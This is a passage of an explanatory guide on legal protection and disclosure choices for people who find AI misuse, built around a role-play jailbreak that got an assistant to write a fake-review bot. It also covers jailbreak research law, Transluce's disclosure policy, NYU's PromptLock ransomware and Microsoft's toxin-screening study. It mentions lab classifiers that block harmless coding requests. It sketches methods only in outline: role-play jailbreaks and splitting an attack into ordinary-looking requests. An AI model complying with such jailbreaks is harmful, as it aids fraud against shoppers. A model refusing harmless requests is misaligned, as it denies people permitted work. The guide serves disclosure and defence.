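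The wording helps only when a company adopts it, and HackerOne has a commercial interest in making its customers' programs attractive to researchers. Still, with a shared text, finders wouldn't have to compare each lab's definition of good faith. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a clear statement that a company authorized the research may also help the company show, under some privacy laws, that a researcher's access wasn't a data breach.

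One company's promise doesn't bind another. If the analyst reports the preamble to one lab and that lab forwards it to a competitor, the competitor could still object to the testing. Before GitHub, the code-hosting company, passes on the substance of a report, its policy is to notify the researcher and get a commitment from the recipient not to take legal action. It shares the researcher's name only with written permission. The analyst could ask a lab or coordinator to do the same.

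### Would criminals claim to be researchers?

The obvious objection to a safe harbor is that a criminal could use it as an excuse. For example, the operator of the review program might tell the lab that the program was an experiment to see whether the assistant would help with fraud.

Longpre and colleagues answer that protection should depend on a person's conduct, which someone can check afterwards. Their proposed conditions require researchers to:

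- test only the systems that the lab's rules allow;
- report what they find promptly;
- keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if releasing them would be illegal;
- avoid disrupting services or harming users;
- stop testing if they come across other people's data, report the problem immediately, and delete their copies.

The operator fails most of these, even if the work is called research. The program posted reviews on a marketplace that the lab had no power to put in scope and deceived real shoppers, and the operator never reported anything.

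A more careful criminal, who would be harder to catch, could use a jailbreak to obtain malware, save a draft report, and send it only after the lab closed the account. The requirement to report promptly gives the lab a reason to reject the late report, but the lab would have to decide how many hours or days count as prompt. There is precedent for acting as both criminal and bug reporter, since the extortionist in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected bug bounties from victims.

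This problem is much more serious for the technical safe harbor than for the legal one. A court has time to examine what someone did, and a criminal gains little from a few extra weeks before a lawsuit. But a lab has to decide quickly whether to close an account. If it waits for an outside review, a criminal can keep using the model. If it closes the account first, an honest researcher may lose weeks of work even if the appeal succeeds.

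Whether a lab should approve testers before or after they test depends on the possible harm. If a model might give away instructions for a biological weapon, the lab should approve testers beforehand, because it can't retrieve the instructions afterwards. For the review preamble, the lab could pause the researcher's account, keep their data, and reopen the account within days if they had already sent a report that matched the activity in the logs. An emailed report has a date, so the lab could verify it more easily than a claim about intentions.

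Having an independent reviewer spend half an hour on each of Anthropic's 52,000 appeals would take 26,000 hours. Limiting the review to people who reported a problem before they were suspended would make the work manageable and exclude most criminals.

### What US prosecutors have promised

A company's safe harbor can prevent a civil lawsuit by that company, but it can't stop the government from bringing criminal charges. In May 2022, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. To qualify, a person must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. They must then use what they learn primarily to make that kind of device or service, or its users, safer.

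The department also decided that breaking a website's terms of service isn't enough by itself for federal charges. Its examples include using a pseudonym on a social network that forbids pseudonyms. If the analyst tried the preamble through an ordinary account, breaking the lab's ban on jailbreaks wouldn't by itself justify a CFAA prosecution under this policy.

Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists before charging anyone under the CFAA. If the specialists advise against it, prosecutors must inform the Deputy Attorney General and sometimes get approval. This helps restrain overenthusiastic prosecutors, but the department can withdraw the policy, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or other countries. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that it doesn't affect civil claims either, so a company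 could still sue.

It also isn't clear how much AI research counts as security research. Getting an agent to leak a user's password seems to count, but showing that a model writes racist job advertisements might not, even though both tests could use the same kind of prompt.

Some European countries have put protection into law. Portugal amended its cybercrime law in December 2025 to exempt people who look for vulnerabilities in the public interest. They must do no more than necessary, seek no improper profit, and immediately report what they find to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity authority. The exemption doesn't cover phishing, stealing passwords or installing malware. A statute like this protects people more firmly than a charging policy, but it still covers only looking for vulnerabilities, not privately hunting for criminals.

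### Why a refused copyright exemption was partly good news

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans breaking the digital locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. Researchers asked for one in the round that ended in October 2024 because they feared that a lab could treat jailbreaking its safeguards as breaking a digital lock.

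The Librarian refused, largely because the Copyright Office thought the research probably didn't break section 1201 in the first place. To count as a lock under that section, a measure must require some information, process or treatment before it lets a person in. An AI model's safeguards don't work like that, since an almost unlimited variety of ordinary prompts gets through. A jailbreak prompt also goes through the same processing as any other prompt. It may defeat a safeguard's purpose, but it doesn't disable or remove the safeguard.

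The Office also concluded that opening a new account with valid details after a ban doesn't break a digital lock, and neither does slowing down requests to stay within a limit on how many a user can send. Either might still violate the lab's terms.

The researchers had also failed to show that section 1201 was stopping them. The Office found no example of a lab threatening to use it, even against Southen. The suspensions resulted from the labs' control over their own services, which an exemption couldn't change. The Office also worried that granting one would imply that similar research without an exemption was illegal.

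The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, disagreed on one point. It thought that using a jailbreak to extract hidden instructions that a model was trained not to reveal could count as breaking a lock, so it supported an exemption modeled on the one for security research.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* argues that researchers can now cite the Office's reasoning if a lab threatens them under section 1201. The center's view is informed but not neutral, since it quotes with approval the Hacking Policy Council, which had asked for that clarification. The paper also acknowledges that researchers still have no safe harbor, and that someone who breaks encryption to study a non-security problem may be liable.

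In the final rule (Federal Register, 2024), the Librarian agreed that research on AI security and trustworthiness deserved attention from Congress and regulators, but called section 1201 "ill-suited" to such broad questions. The Librarian also renewed the existing exemption for good-faith security research. The next exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets December 7, 2026 as the deadline for supporters' first comments. A researcher whom a lab has threatened under section 1201 would have the kind of evidence that was missing in 2024.

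### A criminal's server and other people's data

Suppose the analyst finds a password for a second server in the operator's files. Logging in might reveal the operator's name, but the analyst would then have entered a computer without permission.

A safe harbor from the AI lab wouldn't help, because the lab can authorize access only to its own systems. The second server may belong to a hosting company or to a business whose computer the operator has broken into, and the operator's crime doesn't make the analyst's access legal.

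The Justice Department's policy is a poor fit as well. The analyst would be looking for evidence about a person, not testing a security flaw so that someone could fix it. The department also says it will concentrate on people who had no authorization at all to access a computer, which would describe the analyst. A prosecutor might well decline to charge someone who was trying to stop a fraud, but would not have to. Police can get a court order for the server and produce evidence that is easier to use at trial.

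For the same reason, the analyst shouldn't log in to the marketplace as one of the fake reviewers, even to confirm that the password works. The marketplace can check its own records.

Keeping stolen data brings separate risks. In 2024, a ransomware gang published data stolen from the city of Columbus, Ohio, and the mayor said it was unusable. A security researcher known as Connor Goodwolf downloaded some of it and showed reporters that it contained residents' personal information. The city sued him, even though he hadn't broken into its systems and the gang had already published the files. A judge temporarily barred him from accessing or spreading more of the data.

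The safe harbor conditions of Longpre and colleagues would not have protected the analyst in the fake-review case, because they require researchers to delete other people's data. That rule makes sense for a bug in a lab's service, where the lab still has the original records. But here, deleting everything could destroy the only evidence if the operator then wiped the server. The analyst should keep the minimum needed to identify the program and its accounts, store it securely, and ask a lawyer how long to hold any personal data. Sexual images of children are an exception, since possessing them can itself be a crime.

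### State AI laws without a safe harbor

The new AI laws have done little for outside researchers. Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security research, reviewed ten bills from seven US states in August 2026. Four had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that none creates new offenses or liability for researchers, but none contains a safe harbor for authorized, good-faith security research that uses an AI model.

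Disclose.io describes an indirect risk from the bills, several of which require large developers to plan for AI-assisted cyberattacks. A lab that must document its precautions has more reason to refuse requests that look like hacking, and little reason to ask whether the user has permission. If the analyst pasted the review program's code into an assistant and asked how the program got past the sign-up page, the assistant might refuse, or the lab might flag the account.

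Disclose.io labels this an inference, and labs were refusing such requests before the bills existed. The bills also concern disasters roughly on the scale of SB 53's catastrophic risks, which no ordinary security test would approach. Disclose.io answers that a lab can't wait for a disaster before acting, so it restricts the abilities that could lead to one. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5, which also blocks harmless coding requests more often, somewhat supports this.

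Bills and laws differ in whether they could treat authorized testing as a cyberattack. A Michigan bill covers a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", without distinguishing criminals from people testing their own systems. California's law covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. This excludes most work directed by a person but could include an automated scanner that a company has authorized. Connecticut's law handles this best because it defines a cyberattack as access without authorization or beyond it, so an authorized test doesn't count.

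Even Connecticut's definition doesn't forbid a lab from suspending the tester. The analyst has no authorization from the review program's operator, so a safe harbor for authorized testing wouldn't protect someone investigating a criminal's tools. A legislature could separately protect people who analyze malicious code they obtained lawfully and report it promptly.

### The user who built it

Someone who asked an assistant for the review program and now wants to report it has the least protection. The safe harbors above are for people who test a system to expose a flaw. They don't cover a user who built a working fraud tool and let it run, even if that user later reports it.

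Reporting anonymously may not protect the user, because the prompts and times that make a report useful would also let the lab identify the user's account. The lab may then close the account and pass the details to the authorities. Leaving out the prompts would protect the user more, but the lab would learn much less about how to prevent the next case.

A user in this position should stop the program if they can do so without destroying evidence, and speak to a criminal defense lawyer before contacting anyone else. A lawyer can approach prosecutors and ask what they would offer for cooperation. Early cooperation may reduce a penalty, but even a sympathetic employee at an AI lab cannot promise immunity.

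Some builders have done nothing wrong. A programmer might have written the sign-up script to test a client's website and later discovered that the client was using it for fraud. That programmer should save the contract and the client's instructions, which show what they thought the script was for. Whistleblower laws may also protect someone who reports that their employer ordered them to build the review program. These laws mainly prevent retaliation at work and don't necessarily excuse the worker's own part in a crime.

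### Employees of the lab

Confidentiality agreements make it risky for an investigator at the lab to tell an outsider that managers have ignored a serious misuse report. The files may also contain customers' private conversations and company secrets. Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after press reports.

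California's SB 53 protects lab employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab can't punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to whoever uses it. Senator Scott Wiener expanded the bill in July 2025 to combine whistleblower protections with new transparency rules, and a Michigan bill included similar protections (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

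These limits exclude most of the cases a misuse investigator sees. A lab that ignores a review bot hasn't created a catastrophic risk, and its sales staff wouldn't be covered employees anyway. The protection is more useful if the lab has misled the public about its safeguards against catastrophic risks. According to WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025), a developer that breaks the law faces civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so the attorney general could use the employee's evidence to seek a penalty.

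Older laws may help with ordinary fraud. California generally protects employees who tell a government agency or a superior about what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, and the statute isn't limited to AI or to catastrophes. Federal trade secret law also lets a person disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That immunity doesn't cover posting the secret online, and it doesn't determine what an employee may do with a customer's private messages. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill that would protect AI workers specifically.

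EU law has a wider reach. The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026, and it already covered breaches of consumer protection law, which bans fake reviews. It protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff. The EU's AI Office opened a confidential online channel for AI Act reports in November 2025. The directive generally protects people from liability for obtaining the information they report, unless they committed a separate crime to get it. An employee who read the misuse file as part of the job would be in a much better position than one who broke into a manager's email to find it.

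Before sending anything outside the company, the employee should ask an independent lawyer which law applies and which agency can receive the material. The company's lawyers represent the company. The employee can usually describe the case and say where the records are without taking customers' conversations home, and the agency can then demand the records from the company.

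## When should the public be told, and how much?

The lab, the marketplace and the police can all keep a report private while they act on it. A public warning reaches the operator as well as the shoppers, and the analyst can't take it back. But if none of the three replies, a public warning may be the only way to reach shoppers in time.

The analyst could warn shoppers about the fake reviews without releasing the program's code or the wording of the role-play preamble.

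### Who gains and who gets hurt

Shoppers who hear about the reviews can ignore them or ask for a refund, whether or not the marketplace answers the analyst. The prospect of publicity also gives a slow company a reason to hurry, if it believes the finder will publish. In November 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious vulnerabilities it had reported were past its 90-day deadline and still unpublished. It gave the maintainers 30 more days and said it would publish the reports after that.

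Publication can also help defenders the finder doesn't know about. When a chip company fixes a flaw in its driver software, for example, phone owners stay exposed until phone makers add the fix to their own products. Willis calls this delay the "upstream patch gap" and hopes early public notice will shorten it. Similarly, a rival marketplace that reads about the review bot can search its own sign-ups for accounts that behave the same way.

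The main argument against publishing is that other people may copy what they read. Researchers call this an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. The culprit may also learn from the news that someone has the files, as the Mexican attacker could have from Gambit's first summary.

A warning can also be wrong. A rival could have bought the seller's glowing reviews to get the seller banned. Even a correct warning can hurt the victims. If it names a hacked organization that hasn't repaired its systems, other attackers learn that it is still vulnerable. Screenshots of stolen files may spread people's private details further than the thief did.

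### An alert without the instructions

Some of these risks come from announcing that a problem exists, and others from publishing the means to repeat it. Google Project Zero's early notices do only the first, naming the affected product but withholding the technical details. Willis calls such a notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public list of these notices, was still growing in November 2026. According to one entry, the team reported a flaw in Apple's "Image Frameworks" on October 30, and the 90-day deadline expires on January 28, 2027.

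In Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier welcomed the extra pressure the practice puts on companies to patch, but worried that a notice with no indication of severity could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google isn't neutral, because it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. A finder can limit the panic by explaining how serious the problem is, whether anyone is exploiting it and what readers should do. The Apple entry does none of this, but its main audience is companies that build on the affected products.

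AI makes it harder to write an alert about a bug without helping others find it. Different models increasingly find the same bugs, so someone with a capable model could use the words "Image Frameworks" in an alert as a hint about where to search.

Jailbreaks are even harder to describe safely. If the analyst announces that a long role-play gets the assistant to write review bots, readers will know most of what they need to try it, so a public warning should leave out even the general method.

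### Transluce's two classes of flaw

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, adopted written rules for these decisions in August 2026. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026) divides the flaws that staff find into two classes.

A problem must be reproducible and meet three conditions to count as a security vulnerability. It must be clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. Malicious people must be able to exploit it in a way that gives them meaningful help and could reasonably cause concrete harm soon. A specific, feasible technical fix must exist. Most problems with a model's behavior or safeguards belong in the other class, behavioral flaws.

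| | Security vulnerabilities | Behavioral flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Ordinary software vulnerabilities, universal jailbreaks, severe gaps in safeguards against cyberattacks or biological weapons | Flattery, manipulation, deception, harm to users' mental health, hate speech |
| Does the developer hear first? | Generally yes | Transluce decides case by case |
| Longest wait before publication | Generally 60 days after telling the developer | No fixed limit |

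The 60-day limit applies to publicly available systems. Transluce will extend it by mutual agreement if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. If the vulnerability might work on other companies' systems, Transluce may tell those companies too.

For a behavioral flaw, Transluce considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during the waiting period, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. Suppose a chatbot encourages a user's delusions and nobody knows how to train the chatbot to stop. Waiting 60 days to publish would achieve little, while publishing could help families choose a safer product and would be of little use to criminals.

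This is a better starting point for AI than a single deadline, because it takes into account whether secrecy will achieve anything. But universal jailbreaks fit the first class awkwardly. Transluce lists them as security vulnerabilities, although a lab may have no specific fix that stops every variation. Transluce presumably does so because they are dangerous, which seems right, but then the third condition can't be as strict as it sounds.

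The preamble would probably count as a behavioral flaw. Shoppers can't protect themselves by knowing about it, and scammers could use it, so the factors favor telling the lab first. The review program fits neither class, because it isn't a flaw in an AI system. Transluce wrote the policy for problems it finds in its own evaluations, not for abuse that someone finds on a server.

### When Transluce makes exceptions

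Transluce may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as details that would help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It is especially cautious about open-weight models because their developers can't feasibly patch every copy. It may also give a developer more detail than it gives the public.

As another exception, Transluce may give no advance notice to a company that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This protects Transluce from a company that might answer a private warning with a lawsuit, and it gives companies a reason to offer safe harbors. But the company's users, who didn't choose its legal policy, may learn of a flaw before anyone has tried to fix it. Transluce can reduce that risk by leaving out the attack details even when it skips the notice, since the exception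 for dangerous information also applies to these companies.

The remaining exceptions are narrower:

- Transluce may keep some attack prompts secret, so that it can later check whether the developer fixed the general problem or only blocked the published examples.
- It may remove sensitive personal information.
- It may sign confidentiality agreements to get special access to a system, and these can prevent it from following its own policy. It promises to keep to the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement allows.

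The evaluators with the best access to a lab may be the least free to publish. A finder who asks an evaluator for help should ask whether an agreement with the lab limits what it can publish.

Transluce designed its policy to meet AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum issued in December 2025. Under Requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, RAND and SecureBio among the Forum's founding members and notes that the European AI Office endorsed key provisions. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, so the standard isn't an outside check on Transluce.

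Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. He is criticizing the standard's rules on conflicts of interest, not its disclosure requirement, but the same hope might make an evaluator too willing to agree when a lab asks for more than 60 days. Publishing the length of each extension and the reason for it would make this easier to notice.

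### An illustration of the cost of waiting

The arguments for and against publication pull in different directions, and a simple calculation can show which of them matters most in a given case. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a scam cheats h people a day. Publishing the details leads copycats to cheat k more people a day, but warnings prevent a share p of all the harm. The remedy takes Tw days if the finder waits and Tp days if the finder publishes. The number of people cheated before the remedy is then:

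- **Waiting:** h × Tw
- **Publishing:** (h + k) × (1 − p) × Tp

| | Useful warning, faster remedy | Heavy copying, no faster remedy |
|---|---|---|
| People cheated each day now (h) | 10 | 10 |
| Extra people cheated each day by copycats (k) | 5 | 20 |
| Share of harm that warnings prevent (p) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Days to a remedy if the finder waits (Tw) | 60 | 60 |
| Days to a remedy if the finder publishes (Tp) | 30 | 60 |
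| **Total if the finder waits** | **600** | **600** |
| **Total if the finder publishes** | **225** | **1,620** |

In the first case, the faster remedy alone would justify publishing, even if every reader ignored the warning, because 15 people a day for 30 days is 450. If publishing instead helped the operator escape and delayed the remedy, it would still be the better choice as long as the remedy came within 80 days.

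In the second case, publishing would have to bring the remedy forward to about day 22 to result in no more harm than waiting. If the remedy still took 60 days, warnings would have to prevent two-thirds of the harm. An alert with no instructions might do better than either publishing or waiting. If it caused no copying and prevented only a tenth of the harm, the total harm over 60 days would be 540, slightly less than with waiting.

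The model includes harm only up to the day of the remedy, but copycats may keep using the code. If they continued for another 60 days in the second case, with warnings still preventing a tenth of the harm, they would cheat 1,080 more people. The model also keeps daily harm constant while the finder waits, although other criminals may discover the same method. It leaves out harm to sellers ruined by mistaken warnings and to victims whose private details appear in screenshots.

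Publication can also change who gets hurt, which the totals don't show. It may protect 300 current customers but expose 200 people whom the original scammer would never have reached. A finder might reasonably hesitate to publish even though doing so would lower the total.

Nobody in the analyst's position will know these numbers, but the calculation is still useful for finding which guess the decision depends on. If it depends on how quickly the marketplace would respond to publicity, the analyst could ask the marketplace for a date before publishing anything.

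### The ransomware that came from a university

In late August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware locks a victim's files so that attackers can demand money to release them. ESET had found Windows and Linux versions on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. While it ran, the program used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to write scripts that searched the computer's files, copied some out and encrypted data.

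PromptLock turned out to be a research prototype from New York University. Raz, Udeshi and colleagues built it to find out whether a language model could run a ransomware attack from start to finish, and to record signs that would help defenders detect one (*Ransomware 3.0*, 2025). According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the confusion arose because the team had uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal without clearly marking it as academic work.

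ESET said in its announcement that nobody had seen PromptLock in actual attacks and that it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished. But this caveat came in the second paragraph, after the news of the discovery. In ESET's press release, it came in the last of five bullet points, in a sentence that ended by calling the threat "very real".

Some readers missed the caveat. Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* reported that ESET had claimed to discover the ransomware "in the wild", meaning in real attacks. A finder who doesn't know who made something should say so in the headline or the first sentence, because other people will shorten the rest.

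ESET added a correction on September 3, about a week after the announcement. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says that ESET learned of the mistake after two days, so ESET may have known for several days before correcting it. ESET noted that the prototype closely resembled its samples but still described them as the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That description is defensible, since the program did work as ransomware, but "first known prototype" would have been clearer.

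This false alarm probably did little lasting damage, because ESET hadn't accused anyone. The announcement also had some practical value, because it listed digital fingerprints of seven files, which security teams could use to recognize those exact copies. The fingerprints were almost no help to anyone who wanted to build a similar program. The NYU paper would be more useful for that, because it describes the program's design and outlines its prompts.

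No lab could have fixed this problem during an embargo, because the prototype ran on open-weight models and used no special jailbreak. Raz and colleagues phrased each task as an ordinary request and never gave the model the whole plan. Defenders had to learn what such an attack looks like on a computer, which is a good reason to publish the warning signs, though a weaker one to publish the prompts.

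Better labeling might have prevented the mix-up. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's ISED, advises evaluators to explain why they developed a test and which risks it covers. The NYU team could have put a similar note inside the file, with a contact address. Criminals could copy such a note, so ESET would still have needed to call the university before believing it.

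### A flaw that only a few companies could fix

Microsoft's Paraphrase Project kept its discovery private for much longer. Companies that make custom DNA use software to screen each order for toxin genes and genes from dangerous germs. In late 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann began testing whether AI tools for designing proteins could disguise a toxin from that software. They found that the tools could. They did the work on computers, so it showed a gap in the screening but not whether the redesigned toxins would function.

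Horvitz and Wittmann first involved the leaders of two DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. They then assembled a wider team that included a maker of screening software. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, Jacob Beal, who worked for that software maker, asked whom the team could safely tell. The team decided it could include anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours, because telling such a person added little risk and they might be able to help.

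The group worked confidentially for ten months and developed patches for the screening software. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the team delayed publication until companies had widely adopted the patches. The full study appeared in *Science* on October 2, 2025, but Microsoft also lists a December 2024 preprint on the work, so the public could read something about it ten months earlier.

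Waiting made sense here for reasons that rarely apply to a scam. Nobody was known to be exploiting the gap, so h in the cost model was close to zero, and so was the expected harm from waiting. A public warning would have prevented almost no harm, because ordinary people don't screen DNA orders, and the companies that did were few enough for the team to contact privately. If there had been signs that someone was trying to order a disguised toxin, the case for telling every DNA company at once would have been much stronger, but the team still wouldn't have needed to tell the public how to disguise one.

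The team also had to decide what to publish after the patches. It consulted government agencies, biosecurity organizations and policy experts, who disagreed. Some wanted full openness so that other scientists could repeat and extend the work, while others wanted to withhold dangerous details.

The team compromised by publishing the paper and putting the sensitive data and methods under the control of IBBIS, a nonprofit that works on biological safety. Researchers who want access must give their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of experts reviews each request, and approved users sign agreements with confidentiality terms. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how hazardous it is, and can release items when the danger has passed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the system running permanently.

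This lets some outsiders check the work, which complete secrecy would prevent, but everyone else has to trust the committee to approve critics as readily as supporters. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, the Science paper, reports that the patches greatly improved detection of the redesigned sequences most likely to keep their function. Some could still get through, which is a good reason to keep the details restricted even after the fix.

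A small security firm can't endow an archive, and the fake-review program doesn't justify one. But the analyst can use the basic idea by publishing a general account and giving the details only to security staff who explain who they are and why they need them.

### A warning about the fake reviews

In the fake-review case, h isn't zero, because the program cheats shoppers every day. Unlike the DNA companies' customers, these shoppers can act on a warning, so the analyst has a good reason to publish one early, after sending the private reports and saving the evidence. The analyst shouldn't give the marketplace 60 days if it doesn't reply, but it is worth waiting a few days if it replies quickly and starts removing the reviews, so that it can finish.

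Until the host has taken the server offline and saved its contents, the analyst should mention in the warning only what shoppers can already see. If the analyst wrote "We found the server," the operator would know to wipe it. From "Many five-star reviews posted since Monday use the same phrases," the operator would learn only that someone had noticed the reviews, which any careful shopper could have done.

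The warning should name the marketplace and the type of product, show how to recognize the reviews, and explain how to request a refund. It should never include the code, the preamble or the buyers' personal details. Other marketplaces may need the program's sign-up pattern to find similar accounts, and the analyst can send it to their security teams directly.

The analyst should name the seller only if there is evidence that the seller ordered the reviews, such as a payment or a message, and only after asking the seller for a response. Naming the AI assistant is less urgent, because it doesn't help shoppers avoid a bad kettle. If the analyst does name it, the warning should make clear whether the saved sessions prove which model answered or only show which one the operator thought they were using.

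If part of the warning turns out to be wrong, the analyst should correct it the same day and put the correction above the original text, where ESET put its own. The analyst should also send the correction to any reporter or database that repeated the mistake.
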